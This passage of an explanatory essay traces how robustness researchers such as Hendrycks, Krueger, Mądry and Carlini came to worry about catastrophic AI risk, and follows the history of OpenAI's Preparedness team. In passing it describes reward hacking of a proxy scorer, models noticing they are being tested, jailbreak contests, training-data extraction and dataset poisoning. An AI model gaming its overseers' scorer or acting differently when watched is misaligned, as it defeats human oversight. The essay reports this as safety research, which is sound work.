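| Wieland Brendel | University of Tübingen | $590,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Aditi Raghunathan | Carnegie Mellon | $343,235 | Open Philanthropy |
| Dimitris Tsipras | Stanford | $330,792 | Open Philanthropy |
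| Zico Kolter | Carnegie Mellon | $330,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| David Wagner | UC Berkeley | $330,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Robin Jia | University of Southern California | $320,000 | Good Ventures |
| Matthias Hein | University of Tübingen | $300,000 | Good Ventures |
| Cihang Xie | UC Santa Cruz | $265,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Gary McGraw | Berryville Institute of Machine Learning | $150,000 | Open Philanthropy |
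| Cihang Xie (second grant) | UC Santa Cruz | $114,000 | Good Ventures |
| Dan Boneh and Florian Tramèr | Stanford | $100,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Aditi Raghunathan (earlier grant) | UC Berkeley | $87,829 | Open Philanthropy |
| Jacob Steinhardt and three others | None named | $2,351 | Open Philanthropy |

These 15 awards come to about $5.4 million. Nearly half went to Mądry, Schmidt and Tsipras, who had written the 2017 adversarial training paper with two others. Olsson investigated six of the awards, worth more than half the total.

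For most of them, the stated reasoning is the same phrase about AI safety. Open Philanthropy explained the gift to Boneh and Tramèr more fully. It regarded work on the worst-case performance of trained models as a promising way to ensure that the models do "the right thing" in a way that generalises, and it expected such work to be very important for AI safety. It called the gift a "small nudge" and hoped that more money would move the field in a direction that suited its interest in reducing risks from advanced AI.

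### Would the scientists have done the work anyway?

The grants show why the funder paid for the research, but they are weak evidence of what the recipients believed. A scientist can accept money for robustness research while thinking the funder's larger worry is far-fetched. MIT staff reviewed the text about Mądry's grant before publication, so the university knew the stated purpose but did not necessarily share it.

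There is a good case that the money mostly paid for work already under way. Mądry and Kolter had published their best-known defences in 2017, and Wagner had helped Carlini break other people's defences early in 2018, before Olsson could have investigated a grant to any of them. Tramèr was already doing the research that the Stanford gift supported. Mądry also had an ordinary reason to want robust models. "I want society to truly embrace machine learning," he said in JPT's *Doing Machine Learning the Right Way*, and people are unlikely to embrace systems that fail unpredictably.

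The case is weaker for researchers at the start of their careers. Open Philanthropy described its grants to Schmidt, Tsipras, Jia and Xie as early-career support, and Xie's second grant paid for two graduate students. A professor may continue the same research whoever funds it, but the number of students trained in it depends heavily on funding. The grants could therefore have enlarged the field without changing the views of anyone already leading it.

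Mądry, Kolter and Steinhardt, three of the ten researchers who later moved, appear among the recipients. This is little evidence that the funding changed their outlook. A share of a $2,351 reimbursement for computing costs can't have changed the outlook of Steinhardt, who had been advising the funder for years. The funder may also have looked for people who were already sympathetic, in which case their concern came before the money. Most of the other recipients are not among the ten.

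These contacts weaken the strictest form of the robustness-first explanation, in which broken defences alone lead a researcher to fear catastrophe. After 2016, someone in this field could also have met the idea in a research agenda, a co-author's essays or a grant agreement, and years later might describe the experience in the same words as someone persuaded by broken defences alone. Their own results could still have mattered, since an argument about uncontrollable AI is easier to believe after failing to make a classifier tell birds from bicycles. To show that the results came first, we would need a statement from before the contact, which for Carlini means before the 2018 paper with Christiano and for Mądry before the MIT grant.

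## Which researchers were worried before they worked on robustness?

Hendrycks, Steinhardt, Krueger and Gleave are the best candidates for the concern-first explanation. The dates support it most clearly for Steinhardt, who was meeting people worried about superintelligent AI by 2013, and for Krueger, who was involved in AI safety by 2016 and remembers worrying well before that. Hendrycks planned to work on AI safety before he published anything on robustness, but it is unclear whether he was already thinking about extinction. It is harder to tell whether Gleave's concern or robustness work came first. Even researchers who worried first may have chosen robustness for other reasons. Hendrycks has explained his choice in the most detail.

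### Hendrycks's first papers

Hendrycks began AI research during an undergraduate internship in 2016. In a 2024 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution (*GELU, MMLU, & X-Risk Defense in Depth, with the Great Dan Hendrycks*), he recalled wanting to write one paper "before I get into the safety stuff", to show that he could do research. That paper, from June 2016, introduced GELU, a mathematical function that many language models now use. He said he had focused on safety ever since.

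His paper with Gimpel on detecting unfamiliar inputs followed in October. In *Surveying Safety Research Directions*, a talk to other researchers, Hendrycks (2023) called anomaly detection (also called out-of-distribution detection) the first area of safety he had worked in. By his own account, his interest in safety came first and led him to robustness.

But "safety" can mean many things. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned that confident mistakes could "cause serious accidents", giving the example of a medical system that fails to refer difficult cases to a doctor. They feared that such errors would hold back machine learning in medicine. They twice cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the research agenda Steinhardt had co-written, but never mentioned extinction.

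The agenda and the GELU paper came out in the same month, so Hendrycks may have planned to work on safety before he read the agenda, or may have got the idea from it. A recollection from eight years later can't settle the order of events that were perhaps weeks apart. We lack a statement from 2016 or earlier about what worried him and when he began to worry.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) sets out a research agenda with robustness as its first problem. In a commentary on it for the Alignment Newsletter's *Concrete ML safety problems and their relevance to x-risk* (2021), Hendrycks said he had started brainstorming the content five years earlier, and he explained how nearly every problem on the list related to existential risk. This is the best evidence that he was thinking about catastrophe in 2016, but the ideas had changed a good deal since then.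 He thought a version written just a year earlier would have been far more confused, because he needed about that long to adjust his thinking after GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

The commentary shows that his concern predates ChatGPT by at least a year, so his public warnings in 2023 didn't come from a sudden change of mind.

### Leaving extinction out on purpose

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* did not make it obvious that its first author, Hendrycks, was worried about extinction. He said in the commentary that the paper deliberately left out the term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), and only hinted at existential risk or used the phrase "permanent catastrophe", to avoid alienating readers. He wanted more than a third of machine learning researchers to work on safety, and expected to attract them with interesting problems and prestige, not philosophical arguments. In a later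 post, Hendrycks and a co-author said that much of the academic audience would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk.

He took the same approach to teaching. In *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course* (2022), he presented a course he had spent eight months developing and complained that most existing material assumed readers who were unusually open to the idea of existential risk.

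A technical paper that doesn't mention extinction is poor evidence that its author wasn't worried about it. But Hendrycks's admission concerns a 2021 paper, so we can't assume he was already playing down the connection to existential risk in 2016. Although he had a reason to play it down for other readers, he also had a reason to stress it in his commentary, because readers of a newsletter on AI alignment already cared about existential risk.

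### Would the research have made sense anyway?

The case for most of Hendrycks's robustness research doesn't depend on catastrophic risk. In his doctoral dissertation, *Machine Learning Safety* (2022), Hendrycks gives an ordinary academic reason for the 2016 paper: there was little work on anomaly detection with deep networks, and one established approach did barely better than chance.

Hendrycks's best-known robustness benchmark, ImageNet-C, is useful to anyone who wants image classifiers to work outdoors. He and the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich took a standard set of test photographs and applied 75 corruptions to them, including noise, blur and bad weather. Researchers train a model on ordinary photographs and test it on the corrupted ones. Choosing the corruptions in advance stopped researchers from reporting only those their method handled well, and the large number made the test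 harder to game.

The same is true of Outlier Exposure, a method he developed with Dietterich and Mantas Mazeika to repair a weakness of the 2016 detector, which misses unfamiliar inputs when the model is confident about them. During training, the developers show the model some examples that belong to none of its categories, and penalise it for giving any answer other than equal probabilities. For a classifier that chooses between cat, dog and horse, the penalty is:

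−⅓ × (ln p(cat) + ln p(dog) + ln p(horse))

The penalty is lowest, about 1.1, when the probabilities are equal. It is 5.0 for the unfamiliar object in the earlier example, which scored 20, 15 and 10 and so got past the detector with a probability of 0.99. Training therefore lowers the model's confidence. The effect carries over to new kinds of object, so a model trained with rhinos and telephones as outliers also becomes less confident about aeroplanes.

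In his dissertation, which Steinhardt supervised, Hendrycks and his co-authors define their field as emphasizing "long-term and long-tail risks", where long-tail risks are rare but severe. That definition could cover extinction, but also a self-driving car that meets something it has never seen before. Hendrycks probably chose robustness because he cared about safety, but it is much harder to tell how much of that was fear of extinction, at least before 2021.

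### The case for robustness as protection against catastrophe

In the 2021 commentary, Hendrycks linked three kinds of robustness research to specific dangers.

| Research problem | Danger it is meant to reduce |
|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | A powerful AI agent exploits flaws in the model that judges its behaviour |
| Reliability in rare or extreme situations | A powerful system goes off the rails, or starts pursuing the wrong thing |
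| Detecting anomalies and malicious use | Engineered pathogens, malicious users, and deceptive or rogue AI systems |

The first danger is reward hacking, which Hendrycks calls proxy gaming. In the 2023 talk, he described an experiment by John Schulman, a co-author of both research agendas, and others that measures it:

1. The researchers pick a good scoring model and treat its judgements as the truth.
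2. They train a second scoring model, the proxy, on judgements made by the first.
3. They train an agent to get high scores from the proxy.
4. They score the agent's behaviour with both models.

If the proxy's scores keep rising while the first model's scores fall, the agent is exploiting the proxy. Developers could make the proxy more robust or use anomaly detection to catch the exploitation early.

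Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, made a more general case, borrowed from safety engineering:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

A chemical plant can reduce hazard by using less dangerous chemicals, exposure by operating far from towns, and vulnerability by giving workers protective clothing. Hendrycks and Mazeika argued that alignment reduces the hazard from an AI model, monitoring reduces exposure to it, and robustness reduces vulnerability. Their equation multiplies these three factors only to indicate that they interact, not as a calculation.

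They also argued that improving reliability remains worthwhile for longer when the possible failure is permanent. They measured reliability in "nines". A system that succeeds with probability p has −log₁₀(1 − p) nines, so 90% is one nine and 99.99% is four. If the chance of a permanent catastrophe is 1% every year, civilisation lasts 100 years on average. One more nine cuts the annual chance to 0.1% and extends the average to 1,000 years, and the next nine is worth still more.

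The argument is weakest where it links classifiers to risks to civilisation. Nobody knows how much raising a classifier's accuracy on altered images from 90% to 99% reduces the chance of catastrophe, if it does at all. Hendrycks and Mazeika had a partial answer. They thought it simplistic to demand a direct link between a piece of research and a particular disaster, because accidents in complex systems have many indirect causes. Research can help by making safety features cheaper or by improving a field's habits. That is reasonable, but it makes the argument hard to test, since researchers could claim such benefits for almost any robustness paper.

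They did propose one requirement that a paper could fail, which was that safety research should improve safety by more than a general increase in model capability would. They found that anomaly detection could meet this requirement, because some methods improved detection without much change in ordinary accuracy.

Some of Hendrycks's own earlier work fits the requirement less well. In 2019 he and his colleagues reported that pre-training (training a model on a large general data set before its main task) raised adversarial robustness by about ten percentage points over the previous best. Hendrycks and Mazeika later listed pre-training among the advances in general capability that also happen to help safety. The requirement was probably a later refinement, not the reason he took up robustness.

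### The Center for AI Safety and the 2023 statement

Hendrycks founded the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, after finishing his doctorate in 2022. By 2023 it had more than a dozen employees, according to a profile in TIME, and was doing research, training other researchers and informing policymakers. The center's *AI Safety Research* rules out work that makes a model safer only by making it more capable, much as Hendrycks and Mazeika had recommended.

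In May 2023 the Center published the one-sentence statement that placed extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 500 academics and industry leaders signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Krueger says he initiated the statement, while the Cognitive Revolution's host credits Hendrycks with orchestrating it. Both could be right if Krueger had the idea and Hendrycks did the organising.

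The statement gives no reason for expecting extinction and doesn't mention any area of research. People with very different fears could sign it, so a signature is weak evidence of whether the signer's fears were connected to robustness research.

### What changed after Hendrycks left image classifiers behind

By 2023 Hendrycks emphasized human choices more than machine errors. He told TIME that competitive pressure was the largest risk factor, and that an international arms race in military AI would have an 80% chance of ending in a catastrophe that could kill all or most of humanity. The Future of Life Institute's *Dan Hendrycks on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) lists malicious use, races between companies and between militaries, and rogue AI among its topics. He later told Schmidt Sciences that policymakers should make sure AI chips go only to legitimate users.

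He then turned to deterrence. In March 2025 TIME published *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an essay he co-wrote, and he discussed with Lawfare a strategy called "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which states threaten to sabotage rivals' destabilising AI projects. He also edits AI Frontiers, where his page, *Dan Hendrycks*, lists a September 2026 essay warning that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to fill the cosmos with blissful AIs.

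Better image classifiers would do little about any of these dangers. Robustness results are also unlikely to have led Hendrycks to them, and rapid AI progress and international rivalry are likelier causes. The change is one of emphasis, since Hendrycks and Mazeika had already listed arms races and competitive pressure in 2022. His methods have changed far more than his aim, as we would expect if he worked on robustness to prevent catastrophe. But language models also drew many researchers away from image classifiers for ordinary scientific reasons, so this is only modest support for the view that his concern came first.

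Robustness research did affect how he tries to make models safe. In the 2024 interview he said that progress on one image robustness task had been perhaps one or two percentage points a year, and that the problem had looked "almost hopeless". With language models, he and his colleagues tried an easier goal than getting the right answer under attack. Their "circuit breakers" find the internal patterns that accompany harmful output, such as instructions for making a virus, and train the model to scramble them. An attacker who gets past the model's refusals then receives nonsense. The method wouldn't help a classifier tell a cat from a dog, but a language model may be safe enough if it stops working when it would otherwise help make a weapon.

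At the time of the interview, several hundred people were competing to jailbreak 25 models. They jailbroke most of them very quickly. The three models with circuit breakers had resisted perhaps 20,000 attempts over about three days, although Hendrycks said he wouldn't be surprised if someone succeeded the next day.

In 2023 Hendrycks became safety adviser to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and he credited his graduate work on safety with helping him get the position. The Center had warned in its newsletter that a new company from Musk would probably intensify competition and leave less time for safety. Hendrycks told TIME that the warning still stood, but that he would rather be advising the company than not. He held no equity and took a salary of $1 a year. He moved into the role both because the company had a use for his expertise and because he wanted to influence a project that worried him.

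### Steinhardt

Steinhardt has the earliest dated contact with people worried about catastrophe, the 2013 meeting with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His 2016 paper with Percy Liang on estimating a model's error without labelled data is close to robustness research, and the defences with proven guarantees followed in 2018.

The concern and the choice of subject are also plausibly connected. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Steinhardt co-wrote, had suggested adversarial training as a protection against reward hacking. A defence with proven guarantees goes further, because it limits what any attack of a given kind can do. For the linear classifier in the first section, no permitted alteration can move the score by more than 0.3, so a picture that is 0.5 above the boundary is safe even from attacks of this kind that nobody has invented yet. Certified defences aim to give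 deep networks similar guarantees, which would appeal to someone worried about a powerful agent finding flaws that its designers had missed.

It would also appeal to someone who enjoys proving theorems and was tired of seeing defences broken. The order of events is good evidence that robustness research didn't introduce Steinhardt to the concern, but weaker evidence that the concern led to the research. Steinhardt clearly combined the two later, co-writing *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* before co-founding Transluce in 2024.

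### Gleave

Gleave's paper *Adversarial Policies* (2020) studied attacks by another AI agent rather than by a person altering an image. Hendrycks and Mazeika cited it when they argued that removing vulnerabilities makes attacks harder, and they extended the argument to "hypothetical strong AI optimizers". The paper is therefore closer to worries about powerful AI than most work on image classifiers is. But Hendrycks and Mazeika were writing two years later, and their use of the paper doesn't establish why Gleave wrote it.

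Stuart Russell, one of Gleave's co-authors, had already worked on *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), about whether an AI system would let people turn it off. Gleave founded FAR.AI only two years after the paper with Russell. Gleave may already have been concerned and chosen robustness as a useful subject, or may have become concerned while doing the research. The timing is consistent with both, and a statement by Gleave from before the paper would help to show which is right.

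### Krueger

In 2026, Krueger gave a longer account of the early years in two interviews with Mattila in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab*. He had read online about AI becoming superintelligent and killing everyone, and found the arguments fairly convincing, but thought AI was centuries away until he heard about deep learning in 2012 and realised it might happen within his lifetime. He entered the field partly to find out whether the experts could explain why he was wrong, and found that hardly anyone had thought about it. If he remembers correctly, he was already worried before AI progress made the problem seem urgent.

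He gave feedback on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* four years before his training method for distribution shift, so he was involved in AI safety before his best-known robustness work. This is some evidence from the time that he was already worried, though it doesn't prove that he feared extinction.

Krueger's concern about AI better explains why he entered the field than why he worked on distribution shift. He told Mattila that the underlying problem is probably more social than technical, because competition will push companies and governments to hand decisions over to AI. Mattila objected that people are good at resisting new technology, even when it would benefit them. Krueger replied that people who refuse to use AI will lose power to those who use it, and that the users will gain their advantage only by letting the AI decide. Robustness doesn't protect against this and might even speed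 it up, since people more readily hand decisions over to systems that work reliably.

He now thinks extinction is "more likely than not" on the current trajectory, and expects superhuman AI within about four years. Through Evitable, he campaigns for enforceable international limits on what AI systems can do. He has suggested that ending production of advanced AI chips would be the most robust way to stop the race.

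Krueger's experience with distribution shift may have affected his view of safety testing. He left the UK's AI Safety Institute in early 2024, after about six months, partly because he couldn't keep speaking publicly about the risks. His other main reason was that the institute relied on technical research and testing, which he considers immature and likely to give false reassurance. He pointed out that a model may detect when someone is testing it. This is a form of distribution shift, because good behaviour during a test may not carry over to ordinary use, but someone with no background in robustness could also see the problem.

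## How did Aleksander Mądry come to lead OpenAI's Preparedness team?

Mądry, a professor at MIT, went on leave to work at OpenAI around June 2023, and by October he was leading its new Preparedness team. He gave Congress three written statements that year, in March, June and December, but didn't explain either move in them. The dangers he described in December were very different from those in March, and most of the difference is consistent with the changes in his job and in legislators' questions.

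### Three statements to Congress

In March, Mądry told a House subcommittee that AI systems were often brittle. Problems with distribution shift and adversarial manipulation had carried over from older systems to ChatGPT, and he said even experts understood their extent very poorly. He also discussed bias, fraud, fake intimate images and disinformation. He said these risks were "very real" but "also manageable" because researchers had already identified and studied many of them.

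Mądry spent longer on what he called the AI supply chain. A company that wants to screen job applicants will probably buy a tool built on other firms' models, which may all depend on a single base model such as GPT. If the base model is biased against graduates of one high school, every hiring tool built on it may be too, and it is unclear which firm should be held responsible. He thought AI was poorly suited to this layering, because connecting two systems can change how each behaves and neither comes with a guarantee. He also expected that only a few companies could afford base models, which would give them a great deal of power.

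Mądry told a congressman that day that he would be "extremely worried" about the future of AI if the government didn't start asking companies questions, according to MIT News' *MIT professor to Congress*.

In June, Mądry addressed a Senate subcommittee on human rights. He noted in a footnote to his written remarks that he had recently started his leave at OpenAI and was speaking only for himself. He listed existential risk among the dangers that people had already discussed at length, and said he would not go over them again. Existential risk was in the news because the Center for AI Safety had published its statement on extinction about two weeks earlier.

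He chose instead to talk about how AI could undermine democratic decision-making. He imagined a bot posing as a friend on Facebook, chatting about sport, films and food and only occasionally slipping in a political message. One person with enough of these bots could run a campaign that used to need many willing volunteers. His proposed remedies included labels on AI-generated content and a rule, borrowed from anti-money-laundering law, requiring providers of powerful AI to identify their customers and report suspicious activity. He also mentioned "immunising" photographs against AI editing, a technique from his own research group. This defensive use of adversarial examples makes changes to a photograph that are too small to see but disrupt the editing model.

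In December, Mądry wrote to a Senate forum as head of Preparedness, with catastrophic risk as his main subject. He presented a programme to measure and forecast such risks, set thresholds for changing how OpenAI develops and releases models, and search for "unknown unknowns", dangers nobody had yet thought to track.

| | March 2023 | June 2023 | December 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | House subcommittee on cybersecurity, information technology and government innovation | Senate subcommittee on human rights | Senate forum on AI risk and doomsday scenarios |
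| Capacity | MIT professor | MIT professor on leave at OpenAI, speaking personally | Head of Preparedness, presenting OpenAI's approach |
| Main dangers | Unreliability, bias, misuse, dependence on a few base models | Personalised persuasion, scams, loss of trust in records | Persuasion, cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, model autonomy |
| Existential risk | Not mentioned | Named and set aside | Not named, though "catastrophic risk" appears throughout |
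| Outlook | Manageable with continued effort | Optimistic, but work must start now | Work on catastrophic risk has "never been more important" |

### What carried over and what was new

Persuasion is the clearest link between Mądry's testimony and his team's work at OpenAI. He raised disinformation in March and made personalised persuasion central to his June testimony, and OpenAI listed it as the first category when it announced his team in October. The company also ran a contest for ideas about catastrophic misuse, and roughly 70% of the entrants emphasised persuasion. In 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework, although it was the category closest to what Mądry had told the Senate on his own behalf.

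His interest in measurement also carried over. In March he wanted monitoring and auditing to be among the highest priorities, and he complained that AI systems came without performance guarantees. In December he wanted discussion of catastrophe to move from hypothetical scenarios to measurements and forecasts. His June proposal for identifying customers also resembles one of OpenAI's current safeguards, which restricts some capabilities to trusted users.

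Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons were new topics in December, as was model autonomy. In March, Mądry had called AI tools "simply pattern extractors", and in June he said AI only mimics reasoning, "at least as of now". That view is compatible with worrying that a pattern extractor could help someone make a virus, but it is harder to reconcile with fear of a model that pursues its own aims.

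The supply chain had disappeared by December. Bias remained only in a list of OpenAI's other safety work.

### A change of belief, of job or of question?

Mądry's statements don't contradict one another. When he called the risks manageable in March, he meant the ones he had just listed, and engineered pathogens weren't among them. In December he didn't say that those risks had become unmanageable, and he gave no probability of catastrophe on any of the three occasions. He also had good reason to talk about democracy at a hearing on human rights and about catastrophe at a forum on doomsday scenarios.

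He could still have changed his mind after the March hearing. OpenAI released GPT-4 six days later, and by June he had started working there. In December he linked his team's creation to AI development speeding up across the industry. That fits the progress explanation, but he was giving OpenAI's reason for the team, and he may have had other reasons of his own.

A talk he gave that same week, published by FAR.AI as *Preparedness @ OpenAl* (2023), is better evidence of how he saw the job, because he spoke more freely and often in the first person. He divided OpenAI's safety work among three teams:

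- Safety Systems dealt with bad people exploiting OpenAI's systems.
- Superalignment dealt with bad AIs doing bad things to people.
- Preparedness dealt with "bad people doing bad things with AI", including how much more such people might be able to do as AI improved.

The first and third overlap, and the third doesn't easily cover model autonomy, which was on his team's list. But the division shows that he saw his own work mainly as preventing misuse, a subject he had discussed in both earlier testimonies. A different team was responsible for preventing AI from turning on people. He also said that his idea of safety covered anything "merely catastrophic", not only existential risk.

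Mądry told the audience that elaborate scenarios were useful for deciding what to look for, but that his team had to be able to say whether a risk was real or "not real yet". He thought "not real yet" needed especially strong evidence. His other principle was "paranoia", always assuming that the tests had missed something. Both principles would come naturally to someone who had watched researchers declare image classifiers secure too early. But he didn't make that connection in the talk, and a careful scientist from another field might have said the same.

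When someone in the audience suggested a peer-reviewed conference, Mądry agreed, saying he had "just discovered" how little science there was in the area. This makes him sound like a newcomer to the study of catastrophic risk, which counts against the explanation that concern about such risk led him to the role. He must already have known about the idea of catastrophic AI risk, though, because a funder worried about it had supported his research at MIT.

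The evidence that Mądry changed jobs and took up a new question is much stronger than the evidence that he changed his beliefs. Between March and December, he went from asking what would go wrong as society adopted existing AI to asking what a malicious person could do with future AI, but he could have thought both questions important all along.

### The route to OpenAI

Mądry knew Jakub Pachocki, now OpenAI's chief scientist, long before joining the company. Pachocki described their early friendship in This is IT's *Wewnętrzny monolog naszych maszyn! Moja droga* (2025), an interview in Polish. They got to know each other while Pachocki was at Harvard. Both had worked on the theory of algorithms, including the maximum flow problem, and both were unhappy that deep learning worked so well with so little theory behind it. They wondered whether they could develop a better theory.

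Pachocki joined OpenAI in 2017, the year Mądry and his colleagues published their paper on adversarial training. The paper treats robustness as an optimisation problem, which would appeal to an algorithms theorist. Mądry may therefore have taken up robustness largely to understand deep learning, and he could have wanted that without fearing catastrophe. However, Pachocki was recalling these conversations about eight years later, and he didn't mention robustness.

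Mądry gave his own account of the friendship while hosting Before AGI's *Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor* (2025). He recalled that Pachocki came to his office, said it was time to do AI, and asked which of two job offers to accept. One was from OpenAI, and Mądry didn't recognize either name. He later visited the young company and saw early versions of its projects, including a program that played the video game Dota 2. The researchers told him how exciting it was, and he took their word for it.

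These ties explain how OpenAI came to know Mądry, but not how he came to work on catastrophic risk. He may have decided to join the company and to work on catastrophic risk separately, because OpenAI didn't announce the Preparedness team until about four months after he arrived. The company had already made voluntary safety commitments in July, and it presented the new team as part of its contribution to the UK's AI Safety Summit.

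A company in that position would want a leader whom scientists and governments took seriously, and OpenAI already had Mądry, an MIT professor who had testified to Congress twice that year and knew how models fail. This is the best case for the recruitment explanation, but it is circumstantial, and nobody involved has confirmed it. Mądry might equally have proposed the team himself after seeing what OpenAI was building, in which case his own concern would have mattered much more.

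### Why did he leave the post?

OpenAI moved Mądry out of Preparedness in July 2024. (AIChief dates the move a year later, but news reports from the time confirm July 2024.) The Information, which broke the story, reported that the company had told staff he was taking a "bigger role within the research organization", working on reasoning. A person who had seen the announcement thought the new job looked much less prominent than the old one. The Information's headline used the word "removes" and called him a onetime ally of Altman.

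Some people saw Mądry's move as a loss for safety. A former senior employee told Obsolete that at one point Mądry had been the only person in a safety role at OpenAI who was "empowered at all". OpenAI had disbanded its Superalignment team two months before the move, and days after it a group of US senators wrote to Altman about safety at the company.

The move may also have an innocent explanation. Pachocki had recently become chief scientist, and in September OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. Reasoning was about to become central to the company's research, and Mądry, a theorist, might well have wanted to join that work, particularly under Pachocki, an old friend. Safety was still a related part of his new job, according to Rogelberg (2025), in *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’ with a $550,000 salary*.

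Both readings could be true, since OpenAI could have taken away an influential position and given Mądry research he preferred. The anonymous sources describe how important each job was but not what he wanted, and he didn't immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

### Quiñonero-Candela

Early reports differed on who would take over. Kaur, writing for Reuters, relayed that researcher Tejal Patwardhan would manage much of the team's work, while another Reuters report named Quiñonero-Candela and Weng. Obsolete later reported that Quiñonero-Candela became head and Patwardhan ran the team day to day, which reconciles the earlier reports.

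Quiñonero-Candela also had a background in robustness, having co-edited a book on distribution shift that came out in 2009, fifteen years before his appointment. By his own account, he first moved into management that same year and grew steadily more distant from hands-on work. Given the long gap, it seems unlikely that fear of distribution shift led him to work on catastrophic risk. His long experience as a manager is a more likely reason for OpenAI to have chosen him.

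He stepped down around March 2025, after about eight months. The following month, he cheerfully announced on LinkedIn that he was "back to building" after 11 years without contributing code. OpenAI told Obsolete that he had been closely involved in preparing the second version of the Preparedness Framework and would probably continue to contribute to the work. Wanting to program again is reason enough for a manager to leave, and the parts of his announcement that Obsolete quoted don't mention catastrophic risk.

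OpenAI seems to have left the post empty for the next ten months. A spokesperson said that several teams now shared the preparedness work, and that the Safety Advisory Group, chaired by Sandhini Agarwal, had taken over its governance.

### The search and the third head

In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a new head of Preparedness at $555,000 a year plus equity. Altman warned applicants that the job would be stressful and they would "jump into the deep end pretty much immediately". He wanted someone to help defenders use powerful cyber capabilities without giving them to attackers, work out how to release biological capabilities, and build confidence in the safety of systems that can improve themselves. Rogelberg also lists harm to users' mental health as part of the job, which is very different from the team's original subject.

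OpenAI gave the job to Dylan Scandinaro in February 2026, as Tang reported for Bloomberg in *OpenAI names Dylan Scandinaro, who worked on AGI safety at Anthropic*. Scandinaro had been at Anthropic for about nine months, according to StartupTalky's *OpenAI Brings in Ex-Anthropic Talent Ahead of Launch of Powerful AI Systems* (2026). Before that, he was a product manager at Google DeepMind, where he worked on synthetic training data for the Gemini models. He had earlier worked at a robotics company, Palantir and the games-software firm Unity.

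Judging by their titles, none of these jobs was in robustness research, yet The Decoder reports that Altman called him "by far the best candidate". If OpenAI had earlier given the post to two robustness researchers because it required their specialty, the company no longer saw that as a requirement by 2026. It may instead have wanted all along to appoint technical leaders it trusted.

When he took the job, Scandinaro also wrote of "extreme and even irrecoverable harm" and said there was not much time. Such words were easy to write when his new employer had just advertised for someone to prevent that harm, but he chose them himself, and Mądry's 2023 statements contain nothing as stark.

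Less than six months later, his team may no longer have existed. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reported that OpenAI began merging safety with research under a single executive in July, when its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left. OpenAI reportedly disbanded Preparedness at the end of that month. The company denied this and said, as quoted by Constantin, that it had leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to a new head of safety, Saachi Jain.

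The two sides mostly agree that different people are now responsible for different risks, but disagree about whether those people still form a team. This division of responsibility resembles the arrangement OpenAI described after Quiñonero-Candela stepped down. The company's president, Greg Brockman, defended the change as "deeper integration" of research, safety and model development, according to Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. Constantin objects that no single team now has an overall view of the risks.

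It is hard to infer much from any one departure when turnover is this high. Mądry lasted about nine months and Quiñonero-Candela about eight, and Fame Systems' *OpenAI Disbands Its Third Safety Team in Two Years* (2026) notes how briefly Scandinaro had led the team. Their backgrounds have little in common. It is more likely that OpenAI kept reorganising the work than that three people in a row lost interest in catastrophic risk.

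### What Mądry did next

Mądry's later choices are better evidence of his own interests because he had more control over them. Within a month of the reassignment, he had started a podcast, which he introduced in *Before AGI* by asking what people should do to prepare before artificial general intelligence arrives. That question is close to his old team's purpose, though he no longer spoke for the team.

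The episodes he released between August 2024 and July 2025 covered a wider range of topics, including AI policy around the world, algorithmic bias, the benefits of AI for individuals, whether people can trust AI agents, and the history of OpenAI. Luis Videgaray, the guest on policy, had helped him with both of his 2023 congressional testimonies. In the last episode, Mądry asked Pachocki and Sidor about AI that could automate research, and they went on to discuss who would control such a powerful technology. So he was still interested in what very capable AI might do, but catastrophe was only one part of that interest.

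He left OpenAI in May 2026 to start a venture on the economic effects of AI. This suggests that an engineered pandemic was probably not his main fear, though he may think that other people are better placed to prevent one, or that economic upheaval is the more neglected danger. The choice also fits what he told the House in March 2023, before he joined OpenAI. He said that AI would become deeply integrated into the economy, that a few companies would control the models everyone else depended on, and that policymakers should pay attention to who held that power.

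## What changed Nicholas Carlini's mind about AI risk?

Carlini says he began to worry because language models became far more capable than he had thought possible. Before that, he had spent years breaking defences against adversarial examples without fearing a catastrophe. In March 2025 he left Google DeepMind for Anthropic to do frontier-risk research. Unlike Mądry, who has revealed little about his private beliefs, Carlini has published essays on what he used to think, why he was wrong and which fears he still doesn't share.

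### Years of broken defences

Carlini came to machine learning from computer security. He said on the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever (*AI Finds Vulns You Can't With Nicholas Carlini*, 2026) that he got into security largely through penetration testing, attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weak points.

On his website, Carlini explains that most of the conference defences he, Athalye and Wagner tested in 2018 had looked secure only because they broke the existing attack algorithms. A defence can distort the calculation that an attack such as the fast gradient sign method uses to choose its changes to an input, which makes the attack fail. But the damaging changes still exist, and an attacker who looks for them another way will find them.

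He joined Google Brain, later part of Google DeepMind, the same year. He and his colleagues got GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, to reproduce hundreds of pieces of its training data, including personal information. In another project he bought expired web addresses that popular image collections still pointed to, which gave him control over 0.01% of each collection. The model was always the target in this work. For a long time, he told Security Cryptography Whatever, security researchers could only attack models, because models were "too dumb" to help attack anything else.

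Broken defences alone did not alarm Carlini. They were evident by 2018, but he wrote in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* (2025), "I was not worried five years ago."

### The GPT-2 dinner

In 2019 OpenAI invited researchers to a dinner in San Francisco to discuss what GPT-2 might lead to. Carlini went as Google's representative. He believed the model posed no serious risk, and he wanted to argue that OpenAI's caution was unreasonable.

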